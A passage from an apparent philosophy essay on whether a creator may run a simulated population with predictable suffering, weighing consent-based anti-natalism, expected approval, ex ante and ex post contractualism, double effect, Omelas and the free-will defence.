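None of the two thousand possible inhabitants can consent to exist before the creator decides whether to run a program. This lack of consent adds little to the complaint the unfortunate 50 already have, but it may be the only complaint the others have. Seana Shiffrin bases an argument on it in her 1999 paper on wrongful life. Asheel Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, thinks her argument is arguably as persuasive as Benatar's in supporting anti-natalism, the view that creating new people, or new sentient beings, is always or nearly always wrong.

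### Gold from the air

Shiffrin imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, although they don't need the money. He can deliver it only by plane, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. The gold may well be worth more to Unlucky than an unbroken arm, but it still seems that Wealthy should not have put him at risk.

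Shiffrin holds a non-comparative account of harm, so she thinks a rescuer who has to break a drowning woman's arm to pull her out of the water does harm her. She considers the harm justified because it spares the woman a greater one. Wealthy's gold, by contrast, is what Shiffrin calls a "pure benefit", an improvement that doesn't consist in removing or preventing harm. Her other examples include an exceptional memory and twenty extra points of IQ. She thinks it would be wrong to break someone's arm without consent to give them either, though a person might reasonably choose a broken arm in exchange.

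She explains the difference by arguing that harm opens a gap between a person's life and their will, because they have to endure something instead of acting. Choosing the harm themselves can partly or wholly close that gap, but someone else's choice can't close it in the same way.

With Singh's statement of the principle as its first step, the argument against creating people is:

1. It is permissible to knowingly cause someone non-trivial harm without her consent only if this is meant to spare her a greater harm.
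2. Anyone who creates a person knowingly exposes her to non-trivial harm.
3. Nobody can consent to her own creation.
4. Creating someone doesn't spare her a greater harm, because if she were never created, she would not suffer any.
5. So it is impermissible to create her.

Shiffrin thinks that it is wrong to have children without a commitment to share or relieve their burdens, but that procreation may otherwise be permissible. Singh doubts that compensating someone later can make it permissible to have harmed her, but he doesn't defend a complete ban on procreation either.

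If the argument works, it applies to the fortunate 950 as well as to the 50. Each of the 950 has 5 units of suffering, which don't save her from anything worse, and the 25 units of good she receives are a pure benefit. Raising the 25 to 5,000 would make no difference. The same reasoning applies to World B, so each program would wrong all thousand of its inhabitants.

If Ruth lived for fifty years and suffered equally throughout, 2 units would equal a year of her suffering, which counts against dismissing the 2 units in each World B life as trivial. David DeGrazia suggests another defence, for ordinary parents, which is that they usually expose their children to harm but don't impose it. Determinism weakens that defence for a creator, and Singh thinks a lack of consent is a problem in either case.

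The argument allows for degrees of harm, so it can treat what happens to the 50 as a much more serious wrong. But it can't explain why someone would object to World A and not to World B. It also relies heavily on the island example, which may not be a good guide to creating people. Unlucky already had a life that was going well enough, and he could reasonably have wanted Wealthy to leave him alone. If the creator had left an inhabitant of World B alone, she would have had no life at all, and the 10 units of good are everything that makes her life worth having. Shiffrin can correctly reply that she would not have missed it, but this doesn't show that the good in a whole life counts for as little as a luxury added to one.

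### Hypothetical consent

Parents might say that their children would agree to be born if it were possible to ask them. This appeals to hypothetical consent, a judgement about what someone who can't be consulted would agree to. Doctors make similar judgements about unconscious patients.

Singh distinguishes a subjective judgement, based on what this particular person would agree to given her own aims, from an objective one, based on what anyone ought to agree to regardless of their own aims.

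He thinks parents can't use the subjective version because a child who doesn't exist has no aims. They can guess what the child will want from their genes and circumstances, but siblings often want very different things, and some people may wish they had never been born.

A creator with a detailed enough forecast of a deterministic simulation could know what each of the 950 will care about at 40, and perhaps whether each would say that the 25 units of good were worth the 5 of suffering. She would need more information than the table in the worked case, which gives only welfare. Such a forecast would answer Singh's worry about unpredictable children, but the inhabitants still wouldn't have any aims until the creator ran the program.

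Knowing that someone would consent is different from having her consent. A surgeon who is certain that a sleeping patient would agree to have her nose reshaped should still wait until she wakes up and ask. The creator can't ask an inhabitant who doesn't exist yet, but being unable to get consent doesn't give the creator permission to go ahead without it.

The objective version looks more promising because governments and parents often overrule people for their own good, for example by taxing cigarettes or making children go to school. Singh replies that these measures prevent harm, such as illness or the disadvantages of having no education, so Shiffrin's principle already allows them. He argues that we can presume consent when the aim is to prevent serious harm, but not when it is only to provide a benefit.

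He tests this with a tour group asleep on a train through a rainforest. The tour leader sees an extraordinary sunset and, having no time to wake everyone individually, presses a button that sends a mild electric current through the seats and bunks. The shock prevents no greater harm, yet the leader may seem to have done nothing wrong. Singh answers that the case is plausible only because the harm is trivial, unlike the harms that come with a whole life.

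There are cases in between, however. A parent may make a reluctant child practise the piano for years, even though the child would have been all right without music. The child endures a lot of frustration for a pure benefit, and few people think this is always wrong. Rivka Weinberg argues that parents may act paternalistically in creating children too, since children don't have a right to be asked for their consent. Singh responds that serious harm still needs a justification, even if the person harmed has no such right. He is right, but the good in the child's life could be that justification unless we already accept Shiffrin's principle. The piano case is some reason to think her principle is too strict.

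### Proxy consent

If a child is too young to decide about an operation, doctors normally ask her parents for consent. In *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, Alexander Pruss (2026) suggests that parents can consent to a child's birth in the same way.

One objection is that nobody can consent on behalf of a person who doesn't exist. Pruss imagines parents who worry that they will forget to sign medical forms for later children. So they sign one form for every child they have or will have, authorising doctors to amputate a gangrenous leg if no other treatment would work. This consent seems valid even for a child they haven't conceived yet.

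He adds that a child's non-existence makes neither proxy consent nor a violation of the child's autonomy impossible, and that if it ruled out the first, it would seem to rule out the second too. Someone could build a robot that stays dormant for 25 years, then seizes a random 20-year-old and performs cosmetic surgery on her by force. The builder would violate the autonomy of a person who hadn't been born when he built it.

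Another objection is that parents may decide for a child only until she is old enough to decide for herself, whereas being born affects her whole life. Pruss points out that amputations also affect the rest of a child's life. He also thinks the objection has the absurd implication that a couple may not have a healthy child, but may have a child if they learn that any child of theirs would die painlessly at four. The objection would similarly allow a creator to make World B acceptable by ending every life in it at four.

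These replies show that someone can consent on behalf of a future person, but they don't show that such consent is enough to justify creating her. Amputating a gangrenous leg prevents death, so Shiffrin would allow it even without such consent. A better test is whether parents could authorise a doctor to break their baby's arm to give her twenty extra IQ points. Many people would probably say no, or at least be unsure.

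A proxy is also supposed to decide for the patient's sake, but the creator has her own reasons for wanting to run the program. Her consenting for the inhabitants would be like a surgeon signing consent forms for his own patients. An independent guardian would be more trustworthy. A guardian who looked only at an inhabitant's own life could reasonably consent to the +8 lives in World B and the +20 lives in World A, but not to Ruth's.

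### Expected approval

In *Pessimism and Procreation*, Daniel Pallies supposes that most people are worse off for having been born, but argues that creating them can still be permissible if we have good reason to expect that they will approve of having been created. His defense does not claim that anyone would have consented to being created.

In Pallies's main example, you are watching a meteor shower at night and would like your father to join you. He is ill, and waking him will leave him worse off overall, because his headache and nausea will get worse and he will sleep through a sunrise he would have enjoyed as much as the meteor shower. But you know him well enough to be justified in believing that he will be glad you woke him, even when he knows how it affected him. Pallies thinks it may be permissible to wake him. Your father's approval weakens the reason against waking him, even if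 it isn't a reason in favour, so your own wish for company can be enough.

There are limits to what expected approval can do:

- You need good grounds for expecting it.
- The more your father suffers, the more seriously he has to care about seeing the meteors, and some suffering is too severe for any approval to excuse.
- His approval carries little or no weight if he would withdraw it on learning the facts, or if he approves because he hates himself and thinks he deserves to suffer.

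Pallies argues that parents can often stay within these limits. Surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries found that most were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. But studies have also found that more than 15% of American adolescents had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with about 4% of adults. Pallies thinks these rates are compatible with most people being glad to exist. He also thinks parents can be justified in expecting their child's approval, much as a well-prepared hiker can be justified in expecting to finish a difficult hike.

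People's gladness that they exist may just be a bias that evolution gave them. Pallies replies that bias is a greater threat to beliefs than to approval. Suppose someone nearly switched you with another baby at birth, and you would have had a better life, with kinder friends and more satisfying hobbies. You can know this and still be glad the switch didn't happen, because you are attached to the people and projects in your actual life. Pallies thinks nothing is inappropriate about this attitude, and that we can be glad to exist for similar reasons, even if existing is somewhat worse for us than never existing.

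He admits that a soul waiting in heaven, with no attachments yet, should choose the better life. His view therefore differs from the appeal to hypothetical consent. A person can approve of her life because of attachments she formed while living it, even if she would have had no reason to agree to it beforehand.

Every life in World B is good for the person living it, so the creator doesn't need the most controversial part of this view. If she also knows that the inhabitants will be glad to exist, the case for running the program is stronger than Pallies requires. But even if Ruth were glad to exist, her approval wouldn't help the creator, because Pallies thinks it would presumably be inappropriate to approve of a life of unmitigated misery.

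The view is more controversial for lives that are slightly bad. Suppose an inhabitant has 10 units of good and 12 of suffering but is glad to exist because she loves her friends. If everyone has a right not to be given a life that isn't worth living, her creator has violated that right, unless being glad to exist amounts to waiving it. Pallies could say that creating her was permissible. This seems plausible when her net welfare is −2 and much less plausible at −50, though he gives no exact limit.

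Expected approval may also explain, without Shiffrin's principle, what Wealthy did wrong. He dropped gold on people he didn't know and had no idea whether they would think it was worth a broken arm. If he had known the islanders as well as you know your father, and had good reason to think that each would be glad to take the risk, his behaviour would be easier to defend. Singh accepts that such knowledge might affect how harshly we judge Wealthy, though he thinks the act might still be impermissible.

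Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, defends Shiffrin's argument against replies that appeal to paternalism, hypothetical consent, compensation and efforts to minimise a child's suffering. He finds these replies less persuasive than they first appear and concludes that the argument remains a serious challenge to procreation. He seems right about hypothetical consent. But to answer Pallies, a defender of Shiffrin would have to show that a person's well-informed gladness about her life does not weaken the objection to having started it, which is much harder to believe.

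### Human children and artificial minds

Most people who worry about creating conscious machines don't think it is wrong to have children. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI and claims that each would also imply that having children is at best morally problematic. If he is right, people who make these arguments must either accept that conclusion or find a relevant difference between children and machines.

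Chomanski also argues that anti-natalists can accept the creation of some artificial minds. On Shiffrin's argument, if the creator could remove the 2 units of suffering from every life in World B and leave the 10 units of good, the inhabitants would benefit without being harmed, and there would be nothing for them to consent to. Benatar's asymmetry would not count against creating them either. A programmer might be able to create a mind that never suffers, which human parents can't do.

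Lang proposes a difference that would support the more common view that having children is permissible but creating sentient AI is not. Lang calls the opposition to creating sentient AI "anti-AI-natalism" and bases it on the risks to the AI itself. According to Lang, Shiffrin's argument fails against human procreation because parents can reasonably expect their child to endorse having been created, without being deluded. Creators of sentient AI cannot reasonably expect this, so the argument succeeds against them.

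This distinction is sensible for anyone creating a new kind of mind today. Parents can draw on what billions of people have thought about their own lives, but the first creators of a new kind of mind would have no comparable evidence. A simulated human is perhaps an intermediate case. If she thinks and feels as we do, evidence about humans is relevant to her, but it would be less useful if her life were very unlike an ordinary human life.

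However, Lang's distinction depends on what creators can reasonably expect, and a creator with a complete forecast of World B might know more about its inhabitants than any parent knows about a future child. If she knew that all thousand would endorse their lives without delusion, Lang's reason for treating them differently from children would no longer apply. With the same kind of forecast for World A, she would presumably know that the 50 will not endorse theirs, and so would have a stronger reason not to run it than someone who couldn't tell whether they would.

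It is less clear when an inhabitant's endorsement is undeluded. Someone in World B might be glad to exist but believe that her world is an ordinary physical universe. She might feel differently if she learned that somebody had chosen its starting state knowing about every painful day in her life. On Pallies's view, her approval counts for less if it depends on her not knowing this.

A forecast of World B might not show whether an inhabitant would change her mind if she learned the truth, because nobody in World B ever tells her. The creator would need a separate forecast of what would happen if somebody did. Alternatively, the creator could choose a program in which the inhabitants learn the truth and are still glad to exist.

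### Endorsement by design

A creator who can predict whether the inhabitants of a simulation will endorse having been created can also choose a starting state whose inhabitants will all be glad to exist, or program them to be glad.

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) considers several minds whose makers have done something similar. One is a talking cow in a futuristic restaurant that offers itself to a diner, Arthur, as the dish of the day. When he chooses a salad instead, the cow is offended, because its aim in life is to be eaten. Arthur's friends tell him that eating this cow is more ethical than eating the ones he usually does, because this one consents.

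The philosopher Steve Petersen does not defend creating beings that want to be eaten, but he argues that there is nothing wrong with creating artificial servants if they enjoy serving and their desires would survive careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They argue that the cow's mind makes it the diners' equal, but it values its own life less than their enjoyment of a meal. They blame its creators for this and propose that anyone who creates an AI with the moral status of a human being should give it a proper appreciation of its own value.

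Ruth would be a harder case if her creator made her glad to suffer because her suffering helps a health ministry save patients, but left everything else in her life unchanged. (This assumes that her gladness is an attitude and not a pleasure.) Saving patients is a much better cause than providing a steak, and people often admire those who sacrifice themselves for such causes. So it isn't obvious that she lacks self-respect.

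Schwitzgebel and Garza have a similar difficulty with Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to begin a three-day plunge into the Sun to collect scientific data. Its makers have given it values that put the mission first, and it dies in ecstasy, believing that it chose the mission freely. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, develops its own values and eventually chooses the same mission. By the end, the two probes may be identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more its own because it had time to consider other ways of living. They propose that any AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should have a real opportunity to explore and change them.

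The modified Ruth has had no such opportunity, so by this standard her endorsement counts for little. Her case is also worse than Sun Probe's, because the probe at least enjoys its mission.

A deterministic simulation could contain an inhabitant who grows up as Second Probe does. She hears other people's views, doubts her own and decides she is glad to exist. The creator knew she would, and had rejected every starting state in which she decided otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that AI systems with open values could be less useful and more dangerous if their makers can't predict what those values will be. Here the creator knows in advance what the inhabitant will conclude, even though she reflects on her values at length.

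If a simulated person is later glad to have been created, the fact that her creators could predict this doesn't seem, alone, to undermine her endorsement. When someone wakes their father to see a meteor shower, being able to predict that he will be glad is part of what makes waking him acceptable. It is more troubling if the creators selected her because she would endorse being created, since this resembles a cult brainwashing a man into thanking it.

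The comparison isn't perfect, since the man had attitudes of his own before the cult interfered with them. An inhabitant has none before the creator chooses a program, and any program will give her some. The creator could also point out that evolution has biased human beings in favour of being alive, and that Pallies thinks our approval still counts. It would be odd if an inhabitant's approval counted for nothing merely because someone intended her to have it.

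The more important question seems to be whether her endorsement depends on how her life goes. Suppose an inhabitant of World B is glad to exist because of her friends and her work, and would stop being glad if her life became miserable. Her endorsement is then a response to her life, even if the creator foresaw it and chose the program partly for that reason. If she would be equally glad with 10 units of good or with Ruth's 100 units of suffering, her gladness is evidence only of how the creator built her.

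A creator who installs unconditional gladness therefore can't use that gladness to justify running World B. The lives in World B would still be good, at +8 each, but she would need another answer to Shiffrin's question of whether 10 units of good can justify 2 units of suffering that nobody agreed to.

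## What it changes that the suffering is predictable

Human parents also create people who haven't consented, and some of those people have terrible lives. But most parents don't know that their own child will be one of them. They take a risk at fairly good odds. The creator of World A knows in advance that 50 of the thousand inhabitants will have nothing but suffering. She might still defend herself as a parent would, by saying that each inhabitant's odds were good.

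### The lottery defence

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to judge a society impartially, which is to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in it. Someone with an equal chance of being any inhabitant of World A would have a 95% chance of a life at +20 and a 5% chance of a life at −100:

(0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 100) = +14

The same calculation for World B gives +8. A person who had to enter one of the two worlds and cared only about her own expected welfare would choose World A. She might balk at a one in twenty chance of unrelieved torment. Harsanyi would answer that welfare figures should already reflect which gambles a person would accept, so if she turns this one down, −100 understates how bad the torment is for her.

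But no inhabitant ever faced this lottery. Ruth was never waiting to find out which life she would get. World A gives her a life at −100 every time it runs, so her chance of being one of the fortunate 950 was zero, not 95%. The 5% figure is the probability of a bad life that an observer should assign to an inhabitant if the observer knows nothing else about her.

If the laws of physics are deterministic, the main difference between parents and the creator of a simulated population is what they know. Whether a child will step in front of a car when she is ten is then settled long before she is born. Parents who say that the odds were good are describing their evidence, and the creator has better evidence. Even if the laws are not deterministic, and the same child might or might not step in front of a car, a child who inherits a fatal disease may never have had a chance of living without it.

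Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the lottery is only a device for being impartial and nobody needs to have entered it. That is a fair reply when judging which world is better, but it doesn't help the creator justify herself to Ruth, who would have accepted the gamble only if she didn't know who she was.

### Judging prospects or outcomes

Contractualists think we must be able to justify our acts to each person they affect. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only because of what it does to particular individuals, so small benefits to many people can't together outweigh a great burden on one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save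 Ann, no matter how many people would have headaches as a result.

Contractualists disagree about what to do when they don't know who will bear the burden. On the ex post view, they compare the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. On the ex ante view, they compare complaints about each person's prospects before anyone acts, so a complaint about a 1% risk of death is only 1% as strong as a complaint about certain death. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Scanlon held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

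Frick imagines that a virus will kill a million children unless doctors produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one leg paralysed for life.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

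An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He thinks it matters that with Vaccine 3 we know who will die, whereas with Vaccine 2 we know only that someone will.

His main argument begins with a single child, Ann, whose life would be worth 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she died. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. Adding other children in the same position, even a million of them, doesn't change what is best for each child. Whatever happens, the doctor can say that he did what was in each child's best interest when he had to choose.

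The lottery defence of World A has the same structure. Frick's examples involve children who already exist, but we can extend his view to people whom a choice creates. If the creator knows only that 50 of the thousand will suffer, each inhabitant has an expected welfare of +14 and apparently no complaint. If the creator has a list of the 50, Ruth has an expected welfare of −100 and a very strong complaint. Nobody has an opposing complaint, because the 950 will never exist if the program stays off. On the ex post view, the 50 have this complaint whether or not the creator has a list.

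### Does the list of names matter?

Rüger thinks it can't matter much whether anyone knows who the victims are. He alters Vaccine 3 so that doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 whom it won't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival as far as anyone knows, so Frick has to permit this vaccine while forbidding the original. Rüger then adds another vaccine of the same kind that would fail a different 1,000 children. The doctors pick one of the two at random and then recover the names of the children it won't save. Rüger sees no reason for them to switch, since switching would only favour one group of children over another.

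The creator could be in the same position with two programs like World A. She picks one at random, opens its file and finds Ruth's name among the 50. The ex ante view implies that she should now discard that program and run the other, where 50 people whose names she hasn't seen will suffer just as much. It is hard to believe this would be an improvement.

In Rüger's other example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose where he shoots. He can shoot at one box of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at 25 boxes of stronger glass, permanently disfiguring those hostages and lowering their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist tells you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each then has an expected welfare of 9.62 if the villain shoots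 at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist has to let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger objects that this sacrifices a life to spare other people a minor harm, which contractualists were trying to avoid.

World A has this problem too. With 50 tormented lives and 250 fortunate ones, an inhabitant's expected welfare is zero, and it rises towards +20 as the creator adds more fortunate lives, although Ruth suffers just as much. Expected welfare is the inhabitants' average welfare, so it is positive exactly when their total welfare is. A creator without the list therefore finds World A free of complaints in exactly the cases where it is better than running nothing on the total view.

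Frick could reply that the creator must get the list if she can. He permits a vaccine with unidentified victims when identifying them would cost more than anyone could reasonably demand, so a creator who chooses not to open a file has no excuse. But even if the list is too expensive, she still knows that someone will have a life like Ruth's, and not knowing who it will be does nothing for that person. The cost may affect how much we should blame her for failing to find out more, but she already knows enough to see that 50 people will have a complaint.

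The ex post view also has serious problems. It requires doctors to paralyse a million legs when every child would be better off taking a 0.1% risk. It also has troubling implications for procreation. Suppose each birth carries a one in 1,000 risk of a life not worth living. A couple having one child creates only a small risk that anyone will have a serious complaint, but a housing policy that leads to 10,000 extra births has a greater than 99.99% chance of producing at least one such life. If contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that anybody will have it, they may have to permit each couple to have a child but forbid the policy, even though no child's risk is any greater. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) raises this objection using the example of a chemical that cleans polluted groundwater. The ex post view could forbid the state of California to release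 the chemical but permit every county to do so.

### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer proposes another version of the ex ante view, based on objective chances instead of what the decision-maker knows. In one of his examples, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, Bob Johnson would certainly lose a leg. In California, a dust cloud would kill one of forty million people, someone with a rare genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify. Each Californian's risk looks tiny, but the person with the predisposition would be certain to die. Steuwer thinks that she has a complaint at full strength and that the government should choose Florida.

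In another version, a giant roulette wheel picks the Californian who dies, and where the ball will land isn't determined beforehand. Every Californian now really has only a one in forty million chance of dying. Steuwer thinks the government may choose California in this case. He calls the roulette victim "luckless" and the victim with the predisposition "doomed". We can tell the luckless victim that she could easily have survived, but we can't say this to the doomed victim, because she never had a chance.

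This also gives him a reply to Frick's argument about Ann. If she would accept a vaccine only because she doesn't know that her genes make it useless, her hypothetical consent shouldn't count for much. A fully informed guardian would refuse on her behalf. A guardian of all the children knows that there is one child he should refuse for, even if he doesn't know which.

The 50 in World A are doomed in Steuwer's sense, because the starting state settles what will happen to them, including Ruth, before the creator decides whether to run it. Unlike Steuwer's victims, Ruth does not exist yet when the creator decides, but she can later have a complaint about what the creator does now. The creator could replace part of the program with a physical random draw that picks which 50 of the thousand people suffer. If the same thousand would exist whatever the result, each of them would really face the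 lottery.

| View | Fixed program, creator has no list | Fixed program, creator has the list | Physical random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, by what the creator knows (Frick) | No complaint | 50 complaints | No complaint |
| Ex ante, by objective chance (Steuwer) | 50 complaints | 50 complaints | No complaint |
| Ex post | 50 complaints | 50 complaints | 50 complaints |

Steuwer's view is attractive because it explains why a deterministic program could be worse than ordinary parenthood without making everything depend on a list. But it works only if the real world contains objective chances, which Rüger doubts. If there are none, unlucky children in the real world are doomed from the start, just as the simulated people are.

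The view can also favour more suffering. Steuwer discusses a story of a Second World War air base where only one pilot in four survived his missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have flown one-way missions with heavier bomb loads and the other half would have stayed safe. Expected deaths would have fallen from three quarters of the pilots to half, yet the base rejected the plan. Anatol Rapoport, who told the story, couldn't vouch for it. Steuwer thinks the base was right to reject the plan, and would have been right even if nobody knew which pilots were on the one-way flights.

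Suppose a program uses a physical random process that gives each of a thousand inhabitants a 10% chance of torment. Each has an expected welfare of +8, so on Steuwer's view nobody seems to have a complaint, although about 100 people will probably suffer as Ruth does. World A has half as many victims, but all 50 of them have a complaint. It would be perverse to conclude that the program with twice as many victims is easier to justify.

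Perhaps Steuwer's distinction applies only when someone has to bear a burden. A draft lottery can be a fair way to choose soldiers if a country must fight, and Steuwer says that in his own cases avoiding the harm would mean a moral catastrophe. Nobody has to bear the burden in World A, because the creator can leave the program off. A random draw would distribute the suffering more fairly, but it wouldn't justify creating it.

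Some contractualists want to combine the two approaches. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. On this view, Ruth's suffering would support a complaint even if her prospects had been good. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes the related criticism that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If good prospects were all the creator owed Ruth, she would have no claim to anything more once she was in pain.

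### A right against imposed risks

In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Vance starts from a right instead of a test of reasonable rejection. He thinks everyone has a right not to have a significant risk of severe harm imposed on them without their consent. In his main example, everyone naturally drops dead at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, releases a contagious virus that gives people another 80 years on average. He knows it will also have horrific effects on 25% of them, including debilitating diseases, chronic pain and dispositions to murder. Vance thinks Barry acts wrongly even if most of these people still gain overall.

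He argues that parents do something similar. His figures for the United States include an 8.5% chance of debilitating chronic pain, a 12% chance of being raped and a 29% chance of suffering severe physical violence from a partner. Allowing for overlap, he estimates that at least 25% of American children will suffer something horrific. He concludes that their lives may be worth living but are not worth starting.

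The estimate is less secure than it looks, because the survey category behind the 29% covers everything from a partner hurting someone by pulling her hair to attempted choking. It seems wrong to treat all of this as a reason the victim's life should never have started. But Vance's argument is narrower than Shiffrin's, because he objects only to severe harms and thinks procreation could become permissible if the risks were small enough. His argument need not count against World B if the 2 units of suffering in each life come from ordinary illness and disappointment.

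World A is much more clearly open to criticism because, although its 5% risk is lower than Barry's 25%, the harm is a life of unrelieved suffering. The creator might say that human beings face risks of this size too. Vance's reply is that debilitating pain is no less bad for being common.

A creator who has the full list of victims is no longer imposing a 5% risk on all thousand inhabitants. The 950 who aren't on the list lose any complaint about that risk, because they were never going to be victims. The 50 who are on it have a stronger complaint, because anyone with a right against a significant risk of torment surely has a right against the certainty of it.

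Vance also offers a principle of caution. If it is unclear whether an act is permissible but clear that refraining is, we should refrain. In the basic case, leaving both programs off is clearly permissible, so under this principle the creator should run neither until her doubts are gone. This seems too strict for World B, because any serious doubt would be enough to block a good project. The principle also doesn't apply if existing patients will die without the simulation's results, because refraining is then no longer clearly permissible.

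### Suffering as data and as a by-product

Someone can know that an act will hurt people without wanting to hurt them. The intelligence agency in an example from Chalmers can't use this excuse. It wants to know how people react to torture, so it creates simulated humans with working simulated brains and tortures them. Chalmers thinks this would be horrific if the simulated humans can suffer.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, is the traditional way to separate such cases. According to its usual statement, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if:

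1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

In the standard example, one bomber pilot destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill children who live next door. Another kills the same number of children to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Many people think the first pilot's act could be permissible in a just war but the second's could not.

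The agency's simulation fails the third condition because the suffering produces the data. If the subjects turned out to feel no pain, the agency would learn nothing about torture. A health ministry that runs World A to compare policies measures suffering but doesn't need it to occur, since the ministry would still have its answer if the 50 turned out to be perfectly healthy.

This distinction becomes harder to maintain when the creator already has the table. She can't be running World A to find out whether the unequal policy will harm a minority, because she knows that it will. She may want details, such as how long untreated patients stay in pain and which symptoms they find hardest to bear, but then the run is useful to her only if they are in pain. The more she knows in advance about who will suffer, the more likely it is that anything left to learn is about the suffering itself, which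 makes World A more like the agency's project.

Even if the suffering is only a by-product, World A has to meet the other conditions. A rights theorist will say that it fails the first, since knowingly giving Ruth a life not worth living is itself wrong. The fourth is also hard to meet. The pilot who bombs the factory may be saving a country from invasion, whereas the good effect in the basic case is 950 lives that nobody would be deprived of if the creator never ran the program. A large medical benefit would help, but not if it consisted of a thousandth of a unit for each of 50 million patients, because a contractualist wouldn't add those benefits together to outweigh what happens to Ruth.

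A strict welfare-focused theorist will deny that the distinction matters in itself. On this view, if the agency and the ministry cause the same amount of suffering and produce equally large benefits, their acts are equally good or bad. The view has some force, since Ruth's pain feels the same to her whether or not anyone wanted it. A consequentialist can still worry more about the agency. The ministry has a reason to look for a gentler program, while the agency can't make its program gentler without losing its data, and it may want worse pain next time. The consequentialist could also count deliberate cruelty as an extra bad thing in the outcome, but she would still have to permit the torture if the benefits were large enough.

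### Omelas

In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a filthy room. They all know about the child. If anyone took it out and comforted it, the city's prosperity would end that day. Most citizens come to accept this, but some leave the city and never come back.

World A resembles Omelas in that a few people suffer while many do well, but the 950 don't depend on the suffering of the 50. In Sandberg's health policy, the 950 do well because they get care that the 50 don't, and the suffering is a further result of how the ministry distributes that care. If a free painkiller ended the suffering, the 950 would be no worse off. The people of Omelas would lose their prosperity if their victim felt better, so their position is closer to the intelligence agency's.

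It isn't obvious how much weight this should have. An Omelas with 999 citizens at +20 and one child at −100 has a total of 19,880, compared with 14,000 for World A, and it contains one victim instead of 50. A consequentialist will prefer it. Someone who thinks it worse to use a person than to neglect one might disagree, but would have to say that neglecting 50 people is better than using one, and few people would be confident of that.

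The creator of a simulated Omelas would also have an option that its citizens don't. The citizens live in a city that already exists, and rescuing the child would ruin everyone else's life. Those who walk away avoid complicity but do nothing for the child. The creator can choose not to run the program, in which case no child suffers and nobody loses a happy life they already had.

### Inhabitants who hurt one another

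Some inhabitants of World A might cause others to suffer. Suppose that Ruth is in constant pain because a neighbour, Victor, keeps her prisoner and beats her. The creator might say that she only started the program and that Victor is responsible for Ruth's pain.

Theologians have defended God in a similar way. They argue that God could not both give people freedom and guarantee that they would never misuse it, that freedom is valuable enough to justify the risk, and that the people who do wrong are to blame for it. The best-known modern version of this free-will defence is Alvin Plantinga's.

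The defence depends on the freedom to make choices that nobody can settle in advance. Victor doesn't have that freedom, because World A's starting state and rules fix each blow. If being free requires that he could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, he isn't free, and the creator can't blame him.

Many philosophers are compatibilists. They think a person can act freely even if earlier events determined the act, as long as it comes from the person's own reasons in the right way. On their view, Victor may well be free and deserve blame. But then a starting state could also determine that he freely leaves Ruth alone. J. L. Mackie made this objection to theists in 1955, asking why God didn't create people who would always freely choose what is good. The creator can answer that she had only two programs and neither contained a kinder Victor, but she could still have run World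 B or nothing.

So the free-will defence fails for a deterministic program on either account of freedom. Victor's responsibility, if he has any, doesn't reduce hers, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Someone who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer is guilty too. In Alfred Mele's example, a goddess in a deterministic universe assembles a zygote so that the man it grows into will perform a particular act thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether the man is responsible for the act, but the goddess's responsibility is much harder to doubt.

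The same point holds when a prediction isn't quite certain. Vance imagines a woman called Karen who has several embryos and an AI system that predicts their futures with more than 99% accuracy. She discards the ones predicted to become upstanding citizens and chooses one predicted to commit a rape and another predicted to commit a murder. Both predictions come true. Karen can hardly excuse herself by saying that her children made their own choices.

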